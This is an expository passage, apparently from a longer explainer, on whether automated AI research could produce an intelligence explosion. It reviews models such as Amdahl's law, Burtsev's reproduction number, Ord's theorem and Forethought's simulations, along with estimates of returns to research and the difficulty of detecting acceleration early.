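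If AI takes over another tenth of the work every year, at an even rate, research would be twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine. Over those nine years the laboratory would do 23 years' worth of research at the old pace. It would do almost seven of those 23 in the ninth year, as much as in the first five years combined. Somebody watching the share of automated work would see only a steady rise throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the same pattern in Tom Davidson's work on takeoff, with early AI shortening the first stages slightly and later AI shortening the last stages a great deal.

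The formula goes to infinity at full automation, which cannot happen, so Newman estimated the increase instead. He supposed that about 10,000 people contribute to the first AI that matches human researchers, and that its owner could run enough copies, working around the clock, to equal about a million people. That is a hundredfold increase in workers, but progress would increase by less because the extra workers would share the same chips for their experiments. Newman therefore doubted that an explosion would follow. He also expected AI to reach human level in different parts of the job at different times, which would spread the effect over time.

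The calculation depends on two assumptions that rarely hold exactly. One is that researchers keep the same mix of tasks. In practice they do more of whatever has become cheap. Instead of spending two days choosing the better of two experiments, a researcher might ask an AI to write the code for both and run small versions. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can stand in for another, and σ is below one, the limit becomes

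$$\text{speed-up} = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If σ is zero, no task can replace another and the formula reduces to the original one. Raising σ to 0.5, the moderate value from the previous section, squares every speed-up.

| Share of work that becomes instant | Fixed mix of tasks | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 10,000 |

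The figures in the right-hand column are too high for a real laboratory, since researchers would need unlimited amounts of the automated work to reach them through substitution. If AI makes half the work ten times as fast instead of instant, substitution raises the speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.3.

Rebalancing also makes it hard to infer the overall gain from the output of any one activity. METR worked through a case in which researchers' code output had risen eightfold, which could happen whether code and other work are strong complements or near-perfect substitutes. If they are strong complements, the researchers would have moved time away from coding, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, and they would get 2.75 times as much done overall. If they are near-perfect substitutes, the researchers would spend almost all their time coding.

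The other assumption is that people whose tasks disappear can help with the remaining tasks. Engineers who used to write code may be poor at judging research ideas. If they cannot help, the judging takes as long as before and may delay everything else, so the speed-up is smaller than the formula gives.

Even capable helpers cannot always shorten work that has to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it, test it and usually repeat the process. AI research has similar sequences. In every training run, some calculations must wait for earlier ones, so faster chips shorten each run, while more chips only allow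 more runs side by side.

Trammell nevertheless thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump. New copies of an AI start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so a laboratory could coordinate many more of them than it could people. An abrupt step is therefore compatible with the view that bottlenecks limit research.

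How steep the final stretch of progress looks depends partly on how the milestones are defined. Newman had criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, as a bet against Amdahl's law. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he conceded that he had misread the scenario's definition of a superhuman AI researcher. Such an AI must beat people at every research task, including any that would otherwise be a bottleneck, so no slow human task remains once it arrives. Much of the gradual progress therefore happens before the milestone. Newman still found the scenario's largest speed-ups hard to believe, but allowed that his intuition might be wrong.

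### Crossing a boundary smoothly

A system can also have a real threshold and still cross it without a jump. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The reproduction number of an infection is the number of new cases that each case causes. Burtsev's version measures whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or a smaller one after a trip around the loop:

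$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is the amount by which a gain in ability could raise later research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. In this formula, σ measures how quickly research gets harder as AI improves, not the elasticity from the last calculation. Small gains grow from one round to the next if R is above one and fade if it is below one. This condition is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived by adding up the paths around the loop.

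The formula does not include a level of intelligence, so two laboratories with equally intelligent AI can be on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose both have the same AI model and the same research problems, and *a* is twice σ. One checks its AI's output efficiently, so 80 percent of the potential benefit reaches the next model and R is 1.6, well past the threshold. The other has too few reviewers to keep up with its AI's proposals, so only 30 percent gets through and R is 0.6, well short of the threshold. The first laboratory could still have many people in its process. Burtsev notes that such a process can transmit most of the benefit, while a highly autonomous one can waste its output if the results fail evaluation.

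In the simplest version of the model, R also does not depend on the number of researchers or the amount of compute. Increasing either makes gains arrive faster, but it makes the harder problems arrive sooner by the same factor. As in the Jones equation, the speed of progress alone therefore does not show which side of the threshold a laboratory is on.

The time an improvement takes to produce better research determines how soon anyone would notice that R had passed one. Suppose R is 1.1 and this delay is six months. A small lead then grows by 10 percent every six months and takes about three and a half years to double. Adding researchers cannot speed this up without shortening the delay or raising R. If R is two, the lead can double every six months. Burtsev shows that the growth rate passes smoothly through zero as R passes one, so a laboratory just above that threshold looks almost exactly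 like one just below it.

Burtsev simulates several futures that differ only in *a*. Research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of the current approach, and Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to that limit and superintelligence at 80 percent. The peak values of R follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Scenario | *a* | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
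|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the weak case, R exceeds one only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit, well before AGI, and never by more than 6 percent. Yet AGI comes eleven years earlier than it would without feedback. Most of that difference cannot come from R exceeding one, because feedback also has a large cumulative effect when R stays slightly below one.

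The years carry little information because nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The 24-year baseline is loosely based on expert surveys that put the median date for AGI around 2050. The crossing is also smooth partly because the simulation makes χ rise along a smooth curve. Burtsev's model therefore shows that a threshold does not require a jump, but it cannot rule one out. For example, a scientific breakthrough that suddenly extended the limit would make research easier and raise R at once.

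Whether the loop crosses the threshold may depend on more than one company. Burtsev shows that rival laboratories can reinforce each other just as the algorithm and chip loops do. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 from their own work and gain 0.3 from the other's discoveries, their joint reproduction number is 1.1. They could cross the threshold by publishing more, without changing any model.

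### What researchers expect

Researchers who work on these systems also disagree about the threshold. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

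Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same route, in which AI gets better at coding, then handles parts of research on its own, and eventually runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about the obstacles along the way. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas, although one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out experiments from coming up with ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

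Company and university scientists did not take opposite sides on whether the loop would start gradually or suddenly. One company scientist, Participant 6, rejected the idea that self-improvement does not exist today but that somebody will one day get it working. "It seems much more gradual," this participant said, comparing research automation to an increase in the labour supply. Another company scientist, Participant 1, expected a "bootstrapping level", arguing that human time stops limiting progress once models can reliably judge their own answers. The two had similar jobs and access to similar systems, so greater exposure to the technology does not seem to resolve the disagreement.

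Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. These counts are a weak guide to the views of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues recruited seven participants through publications on the subject, eight through related workshops and ten through personal networks and referrals, and people who rarely think about self-improvement had less reason to accept. The first author also devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions. The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts, but they predate the models of 2026.

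Many participants doubted that outsiders would see the change. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected public release. A company might not want to help its competitors, or might earn more by using scarce chips for its own research than by renting them out. Others pointed out that companies need revenue and that their employees leak information.

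In early 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research was unlikely to happen in one recognisable event. He thought that in an important sense it was already happening, and that it would take place almost entirely out of public view. He compared the public to someone standing by a road as one Bugatti passes at 200 miles an hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. The difference is huge to the driver, but the bystander may notice only that both cars were very fast. On this view, even a dramatic acceleration could look like more of the same, and commentators might conclude that research automation had fallen short of expectations. Ball thought people would notice if the second car could fly, meaning if automated research produced a new kind of AI instead of the familiar kind sooner.

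## Whether slow early progress would reveal a fast later stage

Even someone who, unlike Ball's bystander, could see a laboratory's complete research records might be unable to tell early on whether its progress would later become fast. For example, the three automated laboratories in the discussion of the Jones equation each have a fixed stock of chips and take six months to double the efficiency of their algorithms for the first time. After that, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last if r is 1.2, the same time if r is 1.0, and about 7 percent more if r is 0.8.

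### Three laboratories with almost the same first year

The table gives each laboratory's efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1.0 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 24 months | 23 | 16 | 12 |
| 36 months | 170 | 64 | 36 |
| 48 months | 2,100 | 260 | 93 |
| 60 months | 65,000 | 1,000 | 220 |

The accelerating laboratory leads the fading one by about 10 percent after one year and by a factor of nearly 300 after five.

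A gap of 10 percent is much smaller than the disagreement about how fast algorithms improve today. The published estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Some of this spread arises because the lower estimates cover only text prediction, but two estimates for the whole process of building a model still differ widely, at 3.5 and 10. Companies have also published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so the most recent figures are the least reliable. An estimate that a laboratory's efficiency had risen fourfold in a year, give or take 25 percent, would be too imprecise to show which column of the table the laboratory belonged to.

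The trend in doubling times is more informative than the total, because a constant error doesn't affect the trend. A method that misses half of all improvements will make every doubling look too long, but it can still show whether doublings are getting shorter, as long as the share it misses stays the same.

Even so, the trend would take time to detect. Suppose researchers can measure the length of each doubling with an error of about 20 percent. In the accelerating laboratory, they would need about eight doublings before the measured shortening exceeded two standard errors, the usual statistical threshold. Those doublings would take 38 months, and by then the laboratory's algorithms would be 256 times as efficient as at the start. If researchers halved the error, they would need only five doublings, which would still take more than two years.

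Stronger loops can be detected sooner but leave less time to respond. If the AI researchers duplicate no work (λ = 1, so r = 2), each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last, and the trend is visible after three doublings, which take about 13 months. The equation then reaches infinity seven months later, compared with more than four years in the laboratory where r is 1.2. These dates are not forecasts, but they show how much the warning time depends on r.

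All this assumes that r and AI's share of the work stay fixed. If people still do part of the research, progress can slow at first and then speed up as AI's share grows. If AI supplies only half of the research labour in the earlier example of a laboratory with r at 1.2, and the human staff stays the same size, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. Once AI supplies nine tenths of the labour, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. Extrapolating from the early slowdown would therefore miss the later acceleration.

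### Measuring the feedback instead of its results

Researchers do not have to wait for several doublings if they can measure the elasticities directly. In the example, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by 52 percent if λ is 0.6 and by 32 percent if λ is 0.4. A company could look for that difference in a single experiment by giving comparable teams different amounts of AI labour. It would also have to know β. The example fixes β at 0.5, but nobody knows its value for a real laboratory.

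To apply the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived, a company would need r and two other elasticities: how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. An advantage of this approach is that it requires only measuring how much more research gets done with a better model, not a theory of how humans and AI systems differ.

When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort by weighting the growth of each input (people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers) by its share of spending. Suppose people account for a third of spending and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, while chips account for the rest and grow 3.3-fold, which is in line with the published figures. Research effort then triples every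 year. If efficiency also triples, r is 1. But across the published estimates of efficiency growth, r ranges from about 0.4, at which the laboratory's progress would fade, to 2.1, at which it would explode.

Companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing the training compute of recent models, how they divide their research budgets and how much each model contributes to research, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. The most useful figure would be the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, because that input matters most to the loop. Even with better data, the formula would become less reliable when a loop starts to accelerate, because it assumes steady growth.

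Burtsev also recommends checking whether gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains, rather than looking only at the slope of a benchmark. This change might be visible before the fastest phase of progress. To detect it, researchers would have to follow improvements through successive models and measure how much of each one remains after review and training.

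### What can imitate or hide a loop

Growing inputs can make a fading loop look like an accelerating one. Suppose the laboratory with r at 0.8 doubles its stock of chips every year, and its first doubling of efficiency still takes six months. After a year its efficiency has risen 4.2 times, the same as in the accelerating laboratory. After two years it has risen 21 times, compared with 23 in the accelerating laboratory, and after three years about 130 times, compared with 170. The two separate clearly only later, reaching 7,700 and 65,000 times after five years.

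To remove this effect, an analyst has to know how much additional chips speed up research. In this laboratory, doubling the chips speeds it up by 32 percent. An analyst who subtracts that much will see that, without the added chips, each doubling would take longer than the last. If the analyst assumes only 15 percent, the pace will at first look nearly constant, which suggests that the loop is right at the threshold. An analyst could also subtract too much if AI revenue paid for the new chips, because those chips are then partly a product of the slower loop that runs through the economy.

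A company can hide a self-improvement loop just as easily by moving chips from research to serving customers. If the accelerating laboratory moved about a fifth of its research chips to paying customers each year, its progress would not speed up at first, even though r was still 1.2.

Limits are hard to see in advance for a similar reason. When growth follows an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the distance to the ceiling is already covered. At one percent of the ceiling, growth is only one percent slower than it would be with no ceiling. No existing measurement of AI progress could detect that difference, so the same early data fit very different futures. METR argued that its time-horizon data showed exponential growth and that any turning point on a fitted S-curve lay far ahead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*,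 fitted an S-curve to the data and found that the turning point had already passed. They presented this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast. Their warning about the method was fair, but results from later models pointed against a turning point that had already passed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14 hours, and an estimate from other tests put its successor, Mythos Preview, at around 40 hours.

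A change of method can also alter the pace of progress. Ge and colleagues built a second model in which basic ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates. If one method starts to improve rapidly just as another levels off, overall progress can speed up even though no AI system helped to improve either. Conversely, AI might be improving a method faster and faster while that method nears its limit, so that overall ability barely rises.

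The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, worked through a real case. On Anthropic's own capability index, Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in only two, although estimates on Epoch's index put it roughly on trend. Todd considered four explanations:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after a period below the trend.
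- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- AI was acquiring general skills for long tasks, which would keep paying off.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Only the last of these is a feedback loop in research. Todd thought the first two most plausible but could not rule any of them out from one data point. After a fluke or a one-time increase in compute, later models should return to the old trend, whereas a loop should keep them above it. Todd therefore proposed watching the next one or two major releases. If they too were above trend, a fluke would be much less likely, but that result could come from general skills for long tasks as well as from a loop.

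Some measures could even rise to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that succeeds on 99 percent of its tasks fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that succeeds on 99.9 percent fails about once in a thousand. At 100 percent the time between failures is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

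### Ord's theorem

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every new idea instantly made all the AI researchers better. Real improvement happens in steps, because a better training method does nothing for the AI researchers until someone trains a new model with it. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in jumps a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to travel the 30 metres each time.

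Ord models this with what he calls a time-embedded difference equation. Let A₀ be the system's ability at the start, Aₙ its ability after n trips around the loop, and Tₙ the time the nth trip takes, which is the generation time. Then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n), \qquad t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

The function f gives the improvement from each trip, and tₙ is the date on which the nth trip ends. Earlier models in effect combined the size of each step with its duration. Ord separates them and asks under what conditions the curve of ability over time has a vertical asymptote, meaning it rises past every finite level before some fixed date.

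Ord proves that this happens if and only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the improvements add up to an infinite total. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, ability never exceeds a fixed limit, however many generations there are. But if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and together they raise ability past any level.

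Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, and each trip multiplies ability by 2^A, where A is its current value. Ability grows extremely fast, but there is no asymptote, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. In another example, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and each trip adds only 1/n to ability. This loop has an asymptote, even though each improvement is smaller than the one before.

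The speed of the loop therefore matters most, and it probably has a limit. Training a model takes time, as do the experiments that have to come first. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so the theorem rules out an asymptote. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can multiply ability by more than the last one did. Suppose the accelerating laboratory from the table can produce a new model only every three months, and its first doubling still takes six months. After 90 months, when the smooth equation reaches infinity, the laboratory's efficiency is roughly 200 million times its starting level, and each new model is improving on the last by a larger factor than before.

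If each round of self-improvement multiplies ability by a constant factor, growth speeds up only while the rounds are getting shorter. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who repeatedly double the speed of chips, including the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. If a doubling takes at least a month, the sixth reaches that limit, and speed then doubles every month. Ord finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI takes over, become exponential again at a machine's pace, and finally plateau as the system runs into some other limit.

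Both of the theorem's conditions concern the whole future of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can establish them. Suppose the first two generations take 12 and 6 months. The next two might take 4 and 3 months, following the 1/n pattern, which leads to no asymptote. Or they might take 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, so that infinitely many generations fit into two years. The records after two generations would be identical in both cases. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He considers an elasticity above one to be limited evidence for an explosion.

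Ord's conclusion applies most strictly to the asymptote. Local measurements are more informative about whether the next five or ten doublings will get shorter, provided laboratory conditions do not change much in the meantime. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion. That is his judgement about the world and does not follow from the theorem.

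### Generation time as a warning sign

Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage when it is trained on problems with checkable answers. Generation time is a useful indicator because companies can get it from their own records and it avoids arguments about which scale of intelligence to use. Knowing the shortest possible generation time would also show how often, at most, any gain could compound.

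Outsiders would have a harder time detecting a speed-up, because the interval between releases is a poor measure of it. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and that Mythos arrived two months after that. A company can shorten these intervals by releasing smaller upgrades more often, even if no model helps build the next.

A laboratory also has many improvement loops of different lengths. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. The fastest loops would make the most exciting headlines, but each improves only a small part of the system and probably runs out of gains quickly. A useful report would have to specify which loop was timed.

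The main difficulty is that generation time captures only one of the two ways in which progress can speed up. In the example with three-month steps, generation time stays constant while growth gets steadily faster. A falling generation time would therefore be a reason for concern, but a constant one would not rule out acceleration. Generation time would need to be reported with a measure of how much each generation improves on the last.

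### Simulating what happens after full automation

If early progress is such weak evidence about the later stage, one alternative is to estimate the quantities that would drive that stage and simulate it. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden did this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It holds the company's chips constant and tracks progress in software, which here means everything except compute, including data.

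The model is a version of the Jones equation in which research needs both labour and experiments. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress. Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero when software can improve no further. They drew the four inputs below at random from their ranges many times.

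| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace for each doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60 percent of the runs, more than three years of overall AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 percent, more than ten years did. In about 40 percent, more than three years of progress happened within four months, and in about 10 percent, more than ten years did. Chips do not improve in the simulation, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

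The headline result depends less on feedback than one might expect. If full automation made software progress six times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, one year would bring six years of software progress, enough to pass the three-year mark without further acceleration. Given the range in the table, the chance of at least a sixfold speed-up is 60 percent. Fitting ten years of progress into one would take a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17 percent chance. Both probabilities are very close to the simulated results. Feedback still matters in individual runs, where it can make up for a modest initial jump or fail to sustain a large one, but these effects seem to roughly cancel out across runs.

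The speed-up in the first row comes from multiplying research labour by 900 all at once, which no laboratory has done or come close to doing. Even a precise record of how doubling times changed before automation would therefore provide little evidence about the input the forecast mostly depends on.

Much of the evidence for the inputs is guesswork. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden drew partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers about overall progress ranged from 2 to 20. For r, they started from a measured value of 1.4 for image recognition. They raised it to about 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because models improve after their initial training. They then lowered it to 1.2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips and for ideas getting harder to find. A moderate change to any of several of these adjustments would move r across the threshold.

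The model's weakest input is its estimate of the room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden reached it by comparing AI training with human learning and then listing ways to improve on the brain. They guessed, for instance, that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient, but nothing in their argument excludes 3,000. Running the model thousands of times shows what these ranges imply but adds no evidence that they are right. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn against faith in its specific numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress could easily be three times as fast over a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a completely new approach to AI.

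They also tried a gradual start, in which AI begins by adding 10 percent to the pace of software progress and its contribution grows over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one stayed at about 60 percent, and the chance of fitting in ten years rose to 32 percent, probably because this version uses more generous values for r and for the room for improvement. In their model, a modest contribution from AI today is therefore compatible with a very fast later stage, but it is equally compatible with the 40 percent of runs that never reach three years of progress in one.

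### Why more evidence may not end the disagreement

At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, forecasters and researchers with opposing views tried to identify evidence that would distinguish between those views. Toner and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that new data might not settle the matter.

Workshop participants kept misunderstanding one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain helps it past the next obstacle until people are no longer needed. The second begins the same way, but the extra research yields too little improvement and progress stalls. In the third, AI never manages certain tasks, and these hold back everything else. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so it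 may be very fast while people remain essential. All four begin with AI doing a growing share of today's tasks, so the rise in that share since the workshop does little to show which is right.

Each side could also explain away the other's evidence. In mid-2025, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict rapid improvement once engineers fixed it. The growing list of automated tasks impressed those who expected an explosion, but sceptics replied that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. On that view, quick progress through the easy tasks only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. If nobody has found a bottleneck yet, there may be none, or research may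 not have reached it.

Either side's explanation in the mouse-and-keyboard dispute could have been true, but an explanation made after the event can fit almost any result. The dispute would have been a real test if both sides had first predicted how well models would do a year after engineers improved the software.

The workshop still favoured collecting more data, including on how quickly AI moves from one kind of research task to the next. Toner and colleagues arrange these tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. Full automation requires the top rung, but good evidence about that rung may appear only shortly before AI reaches it. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move between the lower rungs, which would give earlier information. This relies on the upper rungs being difficult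 in roughly the same way as the lower ones, which the two sides dispute. When the report appeared in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs.

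## Diminishing returns in past research, and estimates for AI software

Early progress in AI is weak evidence about later progress, so economists also study research that has gone on for much longer. Records from whole economies, chip-making and ordinary software show how much more effort people needed to keep improving them.

### More research for the same growth

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For the United States as a whole, they compared research effort with total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that from 1948 to 2014 productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Over those 66 years, productivity grew to about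 two and a half times its starting level, and research effort to nearly thirty times.

This is hard to see on the logarithmic charts usually used to show such progress. Every doubling takes up the same height on these charts, so growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line, as in charts of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. The charts don't show how many researchers the growth required. If a thousand researchers produce growth of 1.4 percent a year, and later it takes thirty thousand to produce the same growth, the line stays straight while each researcher's share of the growth falls to a thirtieth of what it was. Measuring in percentages exaggerates the fall somewhat, because 1.4 percent of a more productive economy is a bigger gain. But productivity rose only two and a half times, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell to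 less than a tenth of its earlier level.

Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern in individual industries. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that steady growth has required ever more research, from agriculture to semiconductors.

But r, the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research, is not low everywhere. For the American economy it is about 0.3. For computer hardware, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated it at about 7 historically and about 5 for the graphics chips of 2006 to 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high. At an r of 7, the cost of computing power halves seven times while the industry spends as much on research as it had in its entire previous history. The next seven halvings cost twice as much. Returns therefore diminish in both the economy and hardware, but the two values of r are on opposite sides of the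 threshold and differ by a factor of more than twenty. Only data on software can show which of them AI software resembles.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

For software, the simplest estimate of r is again the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The figures that Erdil and colleagues used imply that the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every thirteen months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times (13/9) for each doubling of researchers.

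This shortcut can mislead in a young field, where efficiency may grow quickly partly because the easy ideas have not yet been used up. Dividing attributes that part of the growth to the researchers.

Estimates for computer chess show how large the error can be. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, record how much stronger each version plays, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into equivalent savings of computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted the full Jones equation to 255 measurements, including a sudden jump in 2020 when the program adopted a neural network, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

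The fitted exponents for Stockfish, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, are almost the same as those of the laboratory in the earlier examples whose progress slows. If AI research had the same exponents as Stockfish, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6 percent longer than the last.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight because it uses the best data. But that estimate is little more than one standard error below one, so it doesn't exclude an r above one. Developers may also have run more tests when the program looked easy to improve, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. Because each test uses computer time, the estimate describes what more experiments achieve, whereas an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would mainly be adding researchers.

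| Software | What efficiency means | Efficiency doubled about every | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computing time for a given strength of play | 1.5 years | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Image recognition | Compute for training | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | Computing time | 6 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
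| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | Computing time | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

The range for chess comes from the standard error of the estimate. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They therefore started from an almost uninformative assumption, that r had a 90 percent chance of being between 0.03 and 37, and used the observed rate to narrow that range. This narrowed it a good deal, but a single observation cannot test whether the equation fits the field.

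The only range entirely above one is also the least secure, because it relies on a two-year doubling time for SAT solvers that nobody measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from another team's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware speed doubled every two years.

Image recognition is closer to modern AI, but its r depends on how one measures efficiency. OpenAI estimated that training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, rather than every nine months. With the same growth in researchers, the slower rate would reduce the simple ratio from 1.45 to about 0.8.

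### Adjusting the estimates for AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, like Forethought's later simulation, starts from the r of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it up and then down. Eth and Davidson thought fine-tuning, software that lets a model use tools, and tricks that make a trained model run faster might together as much as double r. New abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture, might double it again. Both doublings would raise r to 5.6, but they settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

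Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms in general, including many unrelated to AI. For problems with large datasets, the typical family of algorithms had improved by 28 percent a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States had grown by around 7 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, an estimate they advised readers to treat with particular caution. The families also varied widely. Close to half had barely improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

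Eth and Davidson then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. The lower values apply if progress needs large experiments. A laboratory with no new chips can't keep running more and larger experiments. It also loses a source of easy discoveries, because each past increase in computing power let researchers try algorithms that had never been practical.

None of these adjustments was measured. The upward ones could multiply r by four, and the downward one roughly halves it. The final range is reasonable as a record of informed judgement, but it depends little on the image recognition data.

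### How fast AI algorithms improve now

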